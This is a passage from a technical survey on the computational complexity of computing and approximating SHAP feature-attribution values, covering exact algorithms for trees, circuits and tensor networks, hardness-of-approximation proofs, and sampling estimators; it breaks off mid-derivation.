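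A count that is hard to compute exactly may or may not have a good approximation. Arenas and colleagues note that counting the accepted inputs of a DNF formula is #P-hard but has an FPRAS, while they prove that SHAP values for the same formulas almost certainly have none. A small absolute error can be easier to achieve. Averaging a logistic regression's output over 10,000 random inputs usually gives its expected output to within 0.01. That estimate provides almost no information about the number of equal splits, but it may be accurate enough for a user of the model.

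## Models and data assumptions that allow exact computation

Each hardness proof in the previous section applies to a particular combination of model, data distribution and SHAP variant. Changing any one of the three can make the problem easy. For example, if a model returns the value of one feature, conditional SHAP is hard to compute under naive Bayes distributions but easy if the features are independent. Interventional SHAP is easy to compute in both cases.

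Marzouk and colleagues worked out which combinations are feasible for several common models. Besides independent features and empirical distributions, they consider hidden Markov models, which generate the features one after another. At each step the process moves between hidden states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, and the new state determines the probabilities of the next feature's values. Independent features are a special case. So is the empirical distribution of any dataset, because the hidden state can be a row number that is chosen at random at the start and never changes, with each step outputting that row's next entry.

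| Model | SHAP variant | Independent features | Empirical distribution | Hidden Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, regression ensemble of trees, linear regression | Baseline, interventional | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Decision tree, regression ensemble of trees, linear regression | Conditional | polynomial | NP-hard | #P-hard |
| Classification ensemble (trees vote) | Baseline | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |
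| Classification ensemble (trees vote) | Interventional, conditional | #P-hard | NP-hard | #P-hard |
| Neural network with sigmoid activations | Baseline | not polynomial unless P = NP | not polynomial unless P = NP | not polynomial unless P = NP |
| Neural network with sigmoid activations | Interventional | NP-hard | not polynomial unless P = NP | NP-hard |
| Neural network with sigmoid activations | Conditional | NP-hard | no entry | NP-hard |

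Baseline SHAP doesn't use a data distribution, so its entries are the same in every column. The "NP-hard" entries are only lower bounds on the difficulty. For conditional SHAP on a dataset, the proof by Van den Broeck and colleagues establishes #P-hardness. It also covers sigmoid networks, which supplies the missing entry in the last row.

Interventional SHAP over a dataset with a single row equals baseline SHAP with that row as the reference. Any class of models that is hard for baseline SHAP is therefore also hard for interventional SHAP on datasets. For sigmoid networks, the baseline proof again uses the weighted majority game. Deciding whether a player never changes the outcome of a vote is coNP-complete, and a sigmoid network can approximate the game closely enough that the player's SHAP value determines whether this is the case.

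### Decision trees on a dataset

As the table shows, computing interventional and baseline SHAP for a decision tree on empirical data takes polynomial time, but computing conditional SHAP is NP-hard.

Baseline SHAP is easy to compute for a tree because we can treat each leaf separately. A coalition's value is the tree's output on a mixture of the explained input $x$ and the reference $z$, and the mixture reaches a leaf only if it passes every test on the path to it. Let $A$ be the set of features that pass their tests on this path only with their values from $x$, and $B$ those that pass only with their values from $z$. If some feature fails with both values, no mixture reaches the leaf. Otherwise, a mixture reaches it exactly when the coalition contains all of $A$ and none of $B$.

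In a random order, a feature in $A$ therefore makes the difference only if it comes after the rest of $A$ and before all of $B$. If the sets have $a$ and $b$ members and the leaf's output is $c$, the leaf adds

$$c\,\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}\ \text{ for each feature in } A \qquad\text{and}\qquad -c\,\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}\ \text{ for each feature in } B.$$

The classifier $(x_1 \text{ AND } x_2) \text{ OR } x_3$ can be written as a tree that tests $x_3$ first, outputs 1 if $x_3=1$, and otherwise tests $x_1$ and $x_2$. To explain $(1,1,1)$ with the reference $(0,0,0)$, we need only the two leaves that output 1. The leaf for $x_3=1$ contributes 1 to feature 3. The other leaf has $A=\{1,2\}$ and $B=\{3\}$, so it contributes 1/6 each to features 1 and 2 and −1/3 to feature 3. The totals are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, the same baseline SHAP values as before.

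Interventional SHAP values over a dataset are averages of the baseline SHAP values obtained by using each row as the baseline. With 1,000 rows and a tree of 100 leaves, the computation covers 100,000 row-leaf pairs, however many features there are. We can't compute conditional SHAP values one row at a time, because a row's weight in each average depends on how many other rows match the input on the coalition's features.

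### Averaging trees and counting their votes

If a model adds up or averages the outputs of several trees, a feature's SHAP value is the sum or average of its SHAP values in the individual trees. Computing SHAP values for a regression ensemble of 1,000 trees therefore takes about 1,000 times as long as for one tree. This does not hold for a majority vote, because its output depends on whether the number of votes passes a threshold.

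Marzouk and colleagues prove that the majority vote makes the problem hard. They turn a 3-SAT formula with $m$ clauses into an ensemble in which each clause becomes a small tree that votes yes if the clause is true and an extra feature is 1. They then add $m-1$ trees that always vote no. A majority of the $2m-1$ trees is $m$, so the ensemble outputs yes only if every clause is true and the extra feature is 1. If we explain the all-ones input with the all-zeros reference, each coalition of the original variables corresponds to one truth assignment. The extra feature's SHAP value is positive exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula, and deciding whether one exists is NP-complete.

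To see the difference, take a formula with the clauses "$x_1$ or $x_2$" and "not $x_1$ or not $x_2$", and let $x_3$ be the extra feature. The ensemble has three trees. Two assignments satisfy both clauses, those in which exactly one of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is true. Each adds 1/6 to the SHAP value of $x_3$ under majority voting, for a total of 1/3. If the ensemble averages its votes instead, the two clause trees each give $x_3$ a SHAP value of 2/3 and the third gives it 0, for an average of 4/9. This average is easy to compute because it involves each clause separately, but for the same reason it can't be used to determine whether the clauses can be true together.

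The difficulty of computing SHAP values for an ensemble classifier depends on which output is being explained. Boosted-tree classifiers such as XGBoost's usually add up the trees' outputs and convert the total into a probability with the logistic function. SHAP values are easy to compute for the total but #P-hard for the probability, even if every tree makes a single split and the features are independent, because one such tree per feature can represent any logistic regression on binary features.

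### An algorithm for circuits

For independent features, Arenas and colleagues gave a direct algorithm for deterministic and decomposable Boolean circuits, a class of yes/no classifiers that includes decision trees and is much larger. A circuit is deterministic if no input makes two branches of the same OR gate true at once, and decomposable if the branches of each AND gate have no features in common.

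Their example decides whether a conference accepts a paper. The paper must follow the guidelines, and it must either contain a deep theoretical result or else offer both a new framework and nice applications:

guidelines AND (theory OR (NOT theory AND framework AND applications))

The circuit is deterministic because the second branch of the OR requires there to be no theoretical result. It is decomposable because no feature appears in two branches of the same AND.

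The algorithm works from the features up to the output. At each gate it stores a list with one number for each coalition size $\ell$, from 0 up to the number of features below the gate. The number is the gate's expected output given a coalition, summed over all coalitions of size $\ell$. The rules for computing the lists are short:

- A feature that equals 1 with probability $p$ and has the value $e$ in the explained input gets the list $(p, e)$.
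- For a NOT gate, subtract each number from the number of coalitions of that size.
- For an OR gate, add the lists of the two branches.
- For an AND gate, multiply the lists as if they were the coefficients of polynomials. The entry for size 2, for instance, combines sizes 0 and 2, 1 and 1, and 2 and 0.

The branches of an OR gate must cover the same features before we can add their lists. If a branch lacks a feature, we use an AND gate to combine it with an always-true gate on that feature, which has the list $(1,1)$.

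As an example, we explain a model's acceptance of a paper that follows the guidelines and has a new framework and nice applications, but no deep theoretical result. We assume each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1. To compute the SHAP value of the "new framework" feature, we run the algorithm once with that feature fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0.

| Part of the circuit | Framework fixed at 1 | Framework fixed at 0 |
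|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | 1/2, 1 | 1/2, 1 |
| Theory, extended to cover applications | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| NOT theory AND framework AND applications | 1/4, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| OR of the two rows above | 3/4, 3/2, 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| Output | 3/8, 3/2, 2, 1 | 1/4, 3/4, 1/2, 0 |

The two output lists differ by 1/8, 3/4, 3/2 and 1. The Shapley weights for four features are 1/4, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/4, and the explained value of 1 exceeds the feature's mean by 1/2. The SHAP value is therefore

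$$\tfrac12\Big(\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac18+\tfrac1{12}\cdot\tfrac34+\tfrac1{12}\cdot\tfrac32+\tfrac14\cdot1\Big)=\tfrac{15}{64}.$$

The same procedure gives 15/64 for the applications, 23/64 for following the guidelines and −9/64 for the missing theoretical result. The SHAP values of all the features sum to 11/16, the prediction of 1 minus the average prediction of 5/16. The number of arithmetic operations per feature grows in proportion to the circuit's size times the square of the number of features.

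The rules depend on both properties. Adding the lists at an OR gate would count an input twice if it made both branches true. Multiplying at an AND gate requires the two branches to be independent, and they usually aren't if they share a feature.

If a circuit may lack either one of these properties, the problem is #P-hard again. By De Morgan's laws, "A and B" is the same as "not (not A or not B)", so ORs and NOTs can replace every AND in a circuit. The new circuit has no AND gates and is therefore decomposable, though usually not deterministic. Replacing every OR in the same way gives a circuit that is deterministic but usually not decomposable. Both conversions are fast, so an algorithm that needed only one of the properties would work for all circuits, including those whose accepted inputs are #P-hard to count.

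The result also follows from the equivalence between computing SHAP values and computing expected outputs, but the direct algorithm doesn't require solving equations. Arenas and colleagues extend this algorithm to features with more than two values. They note that these circuits can be exponentially smaller than the equivalent decision trees. They also note that one of them, Leopoldo Bertossi, and a co-author have used the algorithm to explain binary neural networks after converting them into circuits. The conversion can't be fast for every network, since SHAP values for such networks are hard to compute in general.

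### What TreeSHAP computes

TreeSHAP is the best-known exact method, and two different algorithms go by that name. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced the original, now known as path-dependent TreeSHAP. It computes a coalition's value by moving down the tree from the root. If the coalition contains the feature that a node tests, the algorithm takes the same branch as the input being explained. If not, it takes both branches and averages their results, weighted by the share of the training data that went each way.

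Doing this for each coalition separately would take exponential time. TreeSHAP instead sends all coalitions down the tree together and records the share of coalitions of each size that reaches each branch, because the Shapley weights depend on coalition size. For $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves and depth $D$, the running time is proportional to $TLD^2$. Lundberg and colleagues report explaining a prediction of an XGBoost model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features in 0.08 seconds.

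The dispute is about what these values mean. The 2018 paper defines SHAP values with conditional expectations and claims in its abstract to compute them exactly, but it describes the algorithm as "estimating" those expectations. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, again claimed to compute exact SHAP values in polynomial time. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) therefore classed TreeSHAP as a conditional method that doesn't assume independent features.

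Users objected in online discussions, and Van den Broeck and colleagues published a counterexample. A dataset has six rows: $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ twice each, and $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ once each. A tree tests feature 1 first and then feature 2. Suppose we know only that feature 2 is 0. Two of the three matching rows have feature 1 equal to 0, so the root's two branches should get weights 2/3 and 1/3. TreeSHAP gives each branch 1/2, because three of the six rows go each way at the root.

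This affects the SHAP values. Suppose every leaf of the tree returns the value of feature 1, and the input being explained is $(0,0)$. The conditional SHAP values are −5/12 for feature 1 and −1/12 for feature 2, while path-dependent TreeSHAP gives −1/2 and 0. If the tree tests feature 2 first, its predictions stay the same, but TreeSHAP returns −5/12 and −1/12, so the result depends on the tree's structure. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) constructs two trees with identical predictions for which path-dependent TreeSHAP gives one feature SHAP values of opposite sign.

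Path-dependent TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values, but for a value function that generally differs from the conditional expectation. The two agree if the features are independent in the training data. Otherwise, the error can be large. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) found a high estimation bias in simulations. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) calls this the "path dependency problem" and attributes it to an implicit independence assumption. Given the #P-hardness proof for datasets, a polynomial-time correction is unlikely to make the values exact in every case.

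The other algorithm, interventional TreeSHAP, computes exact interventional SHAP values for a given background dataset by averaging over it. According to *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023), this algorithm is the default in the standard software, and its results depend only on the model's predictions, not on the layout of the trees.

### Hidden Markov models and tensor networks

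Marzouk and colleagues extend exact interventional SHAP from feature distributions given by a dataset to those given by a hidden Markov model. They do this by converting trees and linear models into weighted automata. A weighted automaton reads the features one at a time and multiplies a vector by a matrix that depends on each value it reads. Similar matrix products give the probabilities of a hidden Markov model, and they also give the Shapley weights because an automaton can count the features in the coalition.

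A SHAP value is then a huge sum of products, but one can compute it by summing over each feature's possibilities in turn. In the same way, $(a+b)(c+d)$ equals a sum of four products but takes only one multiplication to compute. With 30 such factors, 29 multiplications replace a sum of more than a billion products.

For trees, this allows background distributions with much richer dependence among features. Linear regression gains less because LinearSHAP, the standard method for linear models, already gives correct interventional SHAP values when features depend on one another. LinearSHAP assumes independent features, but its formula uses only their means.

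Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, generalize the method. A tensor is a table with any number of dimensions, so a function of 30 binary features is a tensor with $2^{30}$ entries. A tensor network represents such a table as many small tables, combined by multiplying entries and summing over shared indices. Interventional SHAP values are #P-hard to compute for tensor networks in general, because any logical formula that is an AND of ORs can be converted into a tensor network. But the values take polynomial time to compute for tensor trains, in which the small tables form a chain.

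Polynomially many processors working in parallel can also compute exact SHAP values for tensor trains in time that grows only as a fixed power of the logarithm of the input size. The same holds for decision trees, tree ensembles with additive outputs, linear models and linear recurrent networks, which can all be converted into tensor trains. *Interaction Tensor SHAP* (2025) extends both the hardness result and the parallel algorithm to interactions, the joint effects of several features.

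Tensor trains can also be used to study which properties of a neural network make SHAP hard to compute. In a binarized network, all weights and activations are +1 or −1. Computing exact SHAP values for such a network is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer, because one layer of neurons can check all the clauses of a Boolean formula at once. If the width (the number of neurons in a layer) is fixed, the computation takes polynomial time, but the exponent grows with the width.

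A second parameter removes this growth. A binarized neuron switches on when enough of its inputs match the signs of its weights. Let $R$ be the largest number of matches that any neuron requires, and $W$ the width. Converting the network into a tensor train takes time proportional to $R^W$ times a polynomial in the depth and the number of features. For a width of 5 and $R=3$, $R^W$ is only 243, so a network with many layers and thousands of inputs can still be feasible. At the same width, $R=100$ raises it to 10 billion. With a width of 100, even $R=2$ gives about $10^{30}$. The result is therefore useful mainly for very narrow networks.

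### What exact values cost

*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) notes that exact computation is generally feasible only when an algorithm can exploit the model's structure. It lists model-specific methods, including some for Gaussian processes and certain graph neural networks. The algorithm in *Verified SHAP* can eventually reach the exact values for more general neural networks, but its worst-case running time is exponential.

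Another option is to replace the model. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) describes TN-SHAP, which fits a tensor network to the model, either everywhere or near the explained input, and then computes the tensor network's SHAP values. These values are exact for the tensor network, but any error in the fit carries over to the explanation. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) applies the idea to graph data, such as molecules, using a tensor network whose structure follows the graph's. One pass takes time proportional to the number of nodes times $\chi^{\tau+1}$, where $\chi$ is the size of the shared indices and $\tau$ is the treewidth, a measure of how far the graph is from being a tree. With $\chi=10$, $\chi^{\tau+1}$ is 1,000 for a treewidth of 2 and 100 billion for a treewidth of 10.

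Another option is to compute asymmetric Shapley values, which average only over orders that reveal causes before their effects. *Beyond Shapley* (2026) proves that under naive Bayes distributions, these values take polynomial time to compute for exactly those families of models whose ordinary SHAP values take polynomial time with independent features. In the spam example, the spam label always comes first, and the words are independent of one another once we know it, so we avoid the hard sum over coalitions of words without the label. However, we have to accept the causal graph and give up treating all orders equally.

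Assuming independent features often requires the least computation, but an exact algorithm can then give a badly wrong answer about the real population. In the population where the second feature copies the first, the three-feature classifier's conditional SHAP value for feature 3 is 1/12. The circuit algorithm returns exactly 5/24 when it assumes that all three features are independent, so the assumption alone makes the result two and a half times too large.

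## Proofs that a small relative error cannot be guaranteed in general

Counting the inputs that a DNF formula accepts is #P-hard, but Richard Karp, Michael Luby and Neal Madras published an FPRAS for this count in 1989.

Their method corrects for counting inputs twice. The inputs that satisfy a single term (one AND) are easy to count, because the variables outside it can take any value. In $(x_1 \text{ AND } x_2) \text{ OR } x_3$, two inputs satisfy $x_1 \text{ AND } x_2$ and four satisfy $x_3$, which gives six pairs of a term and an input. In five of these pairs, the term is the first one in the formula that the input satisfies. Each accepted input has exactly one such pair, so the count is $6\times5/6=5$. For a large formula, the method estimates this fraction from random pairs. With $k$ terms, the fraction is at least $1/k$, so it is never too small to estimate well.

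This does not carry over to SHAP values, because they depend on the count through a subtraction. With fair-coin features, the SHAP values of an accepted input sum to the share of inputs that the formula rejects, which is 1 minus the share it accepts. Suppose a formula with 30 variables accepts nearly all of its billion inputs. An estimate of the number of accepted inputs to within 1 percent may be off by more than 10 million, so we can't tell from it whether the formula rejects a million inputs, one or none.

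### Recognizing a value of zero

Arenas and colleagues proved that SHAP values for DNF formulas have no FPRAS unless NP = RP, which would mean that randomized algorithms could solve every problem in NP efficiently. Their proof uses the classifier $D \text{ OR } x$, where $D$ is a DNF formula with $n$ variables and $x$ is a new variable. All the variables are independent fair coin flips. The input to be explained has $x=1$ and any values for the other variables.

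Once we know that $x=1$, the output is certain to be 1. The contribution of $x$ to a coalition $S$ of the other variables is therefore $1-v(S)$, and its SHAP value is

$$\phi_x=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|)!}{(n+1)!}\,\big[1-v(S)\big].$$

No term in this sum is negative. If $D$ is always true, then $v(S)=1$ for every coalition and the SHAP value is zero. If $D$ is false for at least one input, the classifier outputs 0 on that input when $x=0$, so the average prediction $v(\text{none})$ is below 1 and the SHAP value is positive. The SHAP value of $x$ is therefore zero exactly when $D$ is always true.

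In the three-feature example, $D$ is $x_1 \text{ AND } x_2$, and $x$ is $x_3$. The SHAP value of $x_3$ for the input $(1,1,1)$ is 5/24, which is positive because $D$ is false for three of its four inputs. If we add the terms "NOT $x_1$" and "NOT $x_2$" to $D$, it becomes true for every input, and the SHAP value of $x_3$ becomes zero.

An estimator with a relative tolerance below 100 percent returns 0 exactly when the true value is 0, except with its failure probability. We can therefore test whether $D$ is always true by checking whether the estimator returns 0. This problem is coNP-complete for DNF formulas. BPP is closed under complement, so a BPP algorithm for the problem would put all of NP in BPP. Ker-I Ko proved in 1982 that NP would then equal RP.

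Always answering 0, without reading the formula, guarantees a relative error of at most 100 percent. Unless NP = RP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a smaller relative error for every DNF formula.

Baseline SHAP has the same problem for some models. In the voting ensembles that Marzouk and colleagues built from 3-SAT formulas, the SHAP value of the extra feature is positive exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. An estimator with a relative guarantee for such ensembles would therefore solve 3-SAT.

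### Formulas without negation

The proof above depends on negated variables. A DNF formula without them is false when every variable is 0, so we already know that it isn't always true. Many hand-written rules have this form, such as "flag the claim if it is large and recent, or if the address is new". Arenas and colleagues proved that a small relative error still cannot be guaranteed for these formulas, even if no AND has more than two variables.

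This proof uses cliques, which are sets of nodes in a graph that are all connected to one another. Given a graph with $n$ nodes, make a variable for each node and an AND for each pair of nodes that are *not* connected. An input to this formula corresponds to the set of nodes whose variables are 1. The formula accepts the set if it contains an unconnected pair, so the sets it rejects are exactly the cliques. Now add "OR $x$" as before and explain the all-ones input. If $c(S)$ is the number of cliques that contain all the nodes in $S$, then

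$$\phi_x=\frac{1}{2(n+1)}\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|)!}{n!}\cdot\frac{c(S)}{2^{\,n-|S|}}.$$

The three-feature classifier corresponds to a graph with two unconnected nodes. Its cliques are the empty set and the two single nodes, so $c$ is 3 for the empty set, 1 for each single node and 0 for the pair. The formula gives $\tfrac16\big(\tfrac34+\tfrac14+\tfrac14\big)=\tfrac5{24}$, which is the correct value.

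The PCP theorem, a result from the 1990s about the limits of approximation, implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish a graph with a clique of $m$ nodes from one whose cliques all have at most $m/3$ nodes. The SHAP values for these two kinds of graph may differ only modestly, so the proof first amplifies the difference. It replaces each node with $r$ copies, connects the copies to one another, and connects copies of different nodes if the original nodes were connected. A clique of $\ell$ nodes then produces $(2^r-1)^\ell$ cliques, because we can choose any nonempty set of copies of each node. With ten copies, a clique of two nodes produces about a million cliques, and a clique of six nodes produces about $10^{18}$.

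Arenas and colleagues use $r=n^2$ copies. For a graph of 10 nodes, the SHAP value of $x$ is then at least $10^{24}$ times larger if the graph has the large clique than if it has only small ones. This factor grows with the size of the graph, so for large enough graphs, an estimate within any fixed relative error below 100 percent can distinguish the two cases. An efficient estimator with such a guarantee would therefore solve an NP-hard problem.

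A relative guarantee is also impossible for lists of prohibitions of the form "not both $a$ and $b$", unless NP = RP. This follows from the previous result because negating a classifier's output only changes the sign of its SHAP values, and swapping the meaning of 0 and 1 in every feature leaves them unchanged. These lists are Horn formulas, for which it is easy to decide whether any input satisfies the formula.

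### Comparing two features

Arenas and colleagues proved that merely deciding which of two features has the larger SHAP value is also intractable in general. If a BPP algorithm could always do this, then NP would equal RP. This holds even for DNF formulas without negation in which each AND has at most three variables.

The proof shows that an algorithm for comparing features could be used to estimate SHAP values. Take two graphs $G$ and $H$ with the same nodes, and let $\theta_G$ and $\theta_H$ be their formulas from the previous proof. Combine them into

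$$(\theta_H \text{ AND } x)\ \text{OR}\ (\theta_G \text{ AND } y),$$

and explain the input where $x$ and $y$ are 0 and everything else is 1. The SHAP value of $y$ minus that of $x$ then equals the weighted clique count of $G$ minus that of $H$. Comparing the two features therefore reveals which graph has the larger weighted count.

We compare the graph $G$, whose count we want to know, with a series of reference graphs whose counts are easy to calculate. Each consists of one large clique and some isolated nodes, and moving one more node out of the clique reduces the count by a factor of less than three. Once we know which two reference counts $G$'s count lies between, their midpoint is within 90 percent of $G$'s exact count. But the previous theorem rules out even a guarantee this weak.

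This problem is hard because of comparisons between extremely close values. For the amplified 10-node graph, the weighted count is below $10^{-32}$, so the decisive comparisons are between features whose SHAP values differ by about that much or less. An absolute error guarantee is enough to rank features whose values are further apart, so ranking methods can work well if they may leave near ties undecided.

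### One hidden coalition

The theorems so far all assume that NP and RP differ. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, give an argument without this assumption. It applies to black-box estimators, which can only query the values of coalitions. Most general-purpose SHAP estimators work this way.

Consider two games. In the first, every coalition has value 0, so all Shapley values are 0. The second is identical except that one hidden coalition has value 1, which gives its members positive Shapley values. An estimator with a relative error guarantee must return exactly 0 for these members in the first game and a nonzero value in the second. But it cannot distinguish the two games until it happens to evaluate the hidden coalition, because all other coalitions have value 0 in both.

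Thirty features form about a billion coalitions. An estimator that queries a million of them finds the hidden one about 0.1 percent of the time. To be right with probability 3/4 in both games, an estimator must find the hidden coalition at least half the time, which takes more than 500 million queries on average if the coalition is chosen at random. The required number of queries doubles with each added feature.

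Such a game arises in baseline SHAP, for example, when the explained input is all ones, the reference is all zeros, and the classifier accepts only one combination of feature values. Inspecting the classifier does not help in general, because deciding whether a Boolean circuit accepts any input is NP-complete.

Musco and Witter conclude that asking for a relative guarantee on each value is "not reasonable". They compare this to hard optimization problems, where the goal is usually a solution nearly as good as the best one, whether or not it resembles it. The hidden coalition also has very little effect on the Shapley values. If it has 15 of the 30 features, each feature's Shapley value is about $4\times10^{-10}$ in magnitude, positive for members and negative for the others. An estimate of 0 for every feature is therefore correct to nine decimal places, even though its relative error is 100%.

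### Values too small to matter

As the 30-feature example showed, an OR of coin-flip features has tiny SHAP values when all of the features are 1. With 31 features, each comes first in one out of 31 orders, and only then does it change the expected output, by $2^{-31}$. Its SHAP value is therefore

$$\phi_i=\frac{2^{-31}}{31}\approx1.5\times10^{-11}.$$

This is also the smallest nonzero SHAP value that $x$ can have in the classifier $D \text{ OR } x$ when $D$ has 30 variables. It occurs when $D$ is the OR of those variables, so that $D$ rejects only one input, which differs from the explained input in every feature.

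An estimator that draws a random order and random values for the missing features gets a nonzero contribution only if the feature comes first and all 31 coin flips give 0, which happens about once in 67 billion draws. Until then, its estimate is 0, a relative error of 100 percent.

This error would not matter to most users, because the classifier returns yes for all but one of about 2.1 billion inputs, so there is hardly anything to explain. But sampling can hardly distinguish this classifier from one that always returns yes, whose SHAP values are all zero.

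A tiny SHAP value can be easy to compute. The 31-feature OR can be written as a decision tree with 32 leaves, and the exact methods for trees return $2^{-31}/31$. The theorems rule out only an efficient method that works for every formula.

The values are tiny here because of how SHAP fills in the missing features. If it sets them by coin flips, at least one is almost certainly 1, so the output is almost certain before any feature is revealed. Baseline SHAP with an all-zeros reference instead gives each feature 1/31, because the output is 0 until the first feature is revealed.

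### When nonzero values cannot be tiny

Database researchers use Shapley values to measure how much each fact in a database contributes to a query's answer. For a yes/no query, a coalition is a set of facts, and its value is 1 if the answer is yes when the database contains only those facts and any that are taken for granted. Leaving a fact out of the coalition removes it from the database, much as baseline SHAP with an all-zeros reference sets a left-out feature to 0.

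In *The Shapley Value of Tuples in Query Answering*, Livshits, Bertossi and colleagues (2019) studied conjunctive queries, which ask whether a database contains facts that fit a fixed pattern, such as an author from California, a paper by that author and a citation of that paper. They proved that for any such query, a fact's Shapley value is either zero or at least the reciprocal of a polynomial in the size of the database.

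To see why, suppose the pattern has $k$ parts and the database has $m$ facts. If a fact ever changes the answer from no to yes, it does so by completing the pattern together with at most $k-1$ other facts. The probability that exactly these other facts come first in a random order, followed immediately by the fact in question, is at least

$$\frac{1}{m(m-1)\cdots(m-k+1)}.$$

With 1,000 facts and a three-part pattern, this is about one in a billion. It shrinks only as a fixed power of the number of facts, while the number of coalitions doubles with each added fact.

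*The Shapley Value in Database Management* (2024) calls this the gap property. For nonzero values, the property gives the lower bound needed to turn an absolute error guarantee into a relative one. If the exact value is zero, the fact doesn't change the answer in any order, so an estimate from random orders is also zero. Sampling random orders is therefore an FPRAS for conjunctive queries and for unions of them, which ask whether at least one of several patterns occurs.

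Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2025) report in *Shapley Revisited* that exact Shapley values are #P-hard to compute even for some very simple conjunctive queries. These values still have an FPRAS, as does the number of inputs that a DNF formula accepts, which is also hard to compute exactly. Bienvenu and colleagues add that practical implementations appear challenging. Detecting a value of one in a billion can take billions of random orders.

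The same proof applies to baseline SHAP for DNF formulas without negation whose ANDs have at most two variables. With an all-ones input and an all-zeros reference, every nonzero value is at least $1/(n(n-1))$ for $n$ features. In the three-feature example, features 1 and 2 have baseline SHAP values of 1/6, which equals this lower bound. Sampling therefore gives a relative error guarantee for these formulas when missing features are set to 0, whereas the clique proof rules one out when they are set by coin flips.

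*The Impact of Negation on the Complexity of the Shapley Value* (Reshef, Kimelfeld and Livshits, 2019) shows that the gap property fails for many queries that contain a negation. One of its queries can be read as "does some member sponsor a non-member?" Suppose a club has 31 sponsor–candidate pairs. In 15 pairs, the sponsor is known to be a member, and the candidate's membership is a fact to explain. In the other 16, the candidate is known not to be a member, and the sponsor's membership is a fact to explain. One of these 16 sponsors can change the answer from no to yes only if all 15 candidates from the first group have joined and none of the other 15 sponsors has. Only one coalition meets both conditions, so the Shapley value of that sponsor's membership is $15!\,15!/31!$, or about $2\times10^{-10}$. If 15 is replaced by $n$ and 16 by $n+1$, the value is at most $2^{-n}$.

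Without the gap property, sampling no longer gives an efficient relative guarantee. Reshef and colleagues show that for certain queries with negation, no other method gives one either, because it is NP-complete to decide whether a Shapley value is zero. *The Shapley Value in Database Management* reports that nobody has found a conjunctive query with negation that lacks the gap property but still has an FPRAS.

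Shapley values can also be hard to approximate for queries without negation if there is no limit on how many facts a query may have to combine. *The Complexity of the Shapley Value for Regular Path Queries* (2022) studies queries about paths in a graph. An FPRAS exists if the query limits the length of the path, for example by asking whether one can get from one city to another in at most three flights. If a query allows arbitrarily long paths and can't be simplified to avoid them, no efficient algorithm can approximate the Shapley value within any fixed ratio unless BPP contains NP. *Shapley Value Computation in Ontology-Mediated Query Answering* (2024) proves similar hardness results for some databases with general rules for deriving new facts.

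The gap property also depends on the Shapley weights. The Banzhaf index, a related measure from game theory, gives every coalition the same weight. Livshits and colleagues describe a conjunctive query and a database with $n+1$ facts to explain, where a fact changes the answer only if it is added before all the others. Its Shapley value is $1/(n+1)$, but its Banzhaf index is $1/2^n$.

### How far the impossibility results reach

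The clique proof covers every class of models that can represent an OR of two-variable ANDs compactly. Neural networks with ReLU activations, whose neurons output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise, can do this with two hidden layers. A majority vote of small decision trees can also do it, using one tree for each of the $k$ ANDs and $k-1$ trees that always vote yes, so that a single true AND gives yes a majority.

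For each of these classes, even a sampling algorithm cannot guarantee a relative error below 100 percent for every model, input and feature in polynomial time, unless NP = RP. This result holds for independent fair-coin features.

The results are about worst cases, so an estimator may still have small relative errors on the models people train in practice. They don't apply to models with efficient exact algorithms, such as single decision trees, and they don't rule out a relative guarantee that covers only features whose SHAP values exceed a fixed threshold.

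Arenas and colleagues leave open whether SHAP values for DNF formulas have an FPRAS when the data distribution is given by a dataset instead of independent coin flips. DNF formulas had seemed the obvious candidate for a natural class of classifiers whose SHAP values are intractable to compute exactly but have an FPRAS. Arenas and colleagues also ask whether any such class exists.

None of these proofs rules out a small absolute error. In the hidden-coalition game and the 31-feature OR, an estimate of 0 is off by only a small amount. More generally, random sampling can guarantee a small absolute error for models with bounded outputs.

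## Proofs that sampling can guarantee a small absolute error

A SHAP value is an average over all possible orders of the features, so it can be estimated from a random sample of orders. An opinion poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one, because its error depends on how many people answer. Similarly, the number of random orders needed to estimate one SHAP value to within a fixed absolute error doesn't depend on how many orders exist.

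### Averaging over random orders

The simplest estimator of this kind is permutation sampling. Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues (2023), in *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions*, credit it to Castro, Gómez and Tejada, who published it in 2009. To estimate the interventional SHAP value of feature $i$ for an input $x$, repeat these steps $m$ times:

1. Shuffle the features into a random order.
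2. Draw a random input from the background distribution.
3. Replace the drawn values of all features that come before $i$ with their values from $x$, and run the model.
4. Replace the drawn value of feature $i$ as well, and run the model again.
5. Record how much the output changed.

The estimate is the average of the recorded changes. To explain feature 3 of the classifier $(x_1 \text{ AND } x_2) \text{ OR } x_3$ on the input $(1,1,1)$, we might draw the order 1, 3, 2 and the random input $(1,0,0)$. With feature 1 known, the classifier runs on $(1,0,0)$ and outputs 0. With feature 3 known as well, it runs on $(1,0,1)$ and outputs 1, so the recorded change is 1. If the next order is 2, 1, 3, features 1 and 2 already make the output 1, so the recorded change is 0 for any random input.

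The expected value of a draw is exactly the SHAP value $\phi$, since the shuffle averages over the orders and the random input averages over the missing features. It remains to bound how far the average $\hat\phi$ of $m$ independent draws can stray from $\phi$. Let $D$ be a single draw and $w$ the width of the range it can fall in. For any $\lambda>0$, Markov's inequality gives

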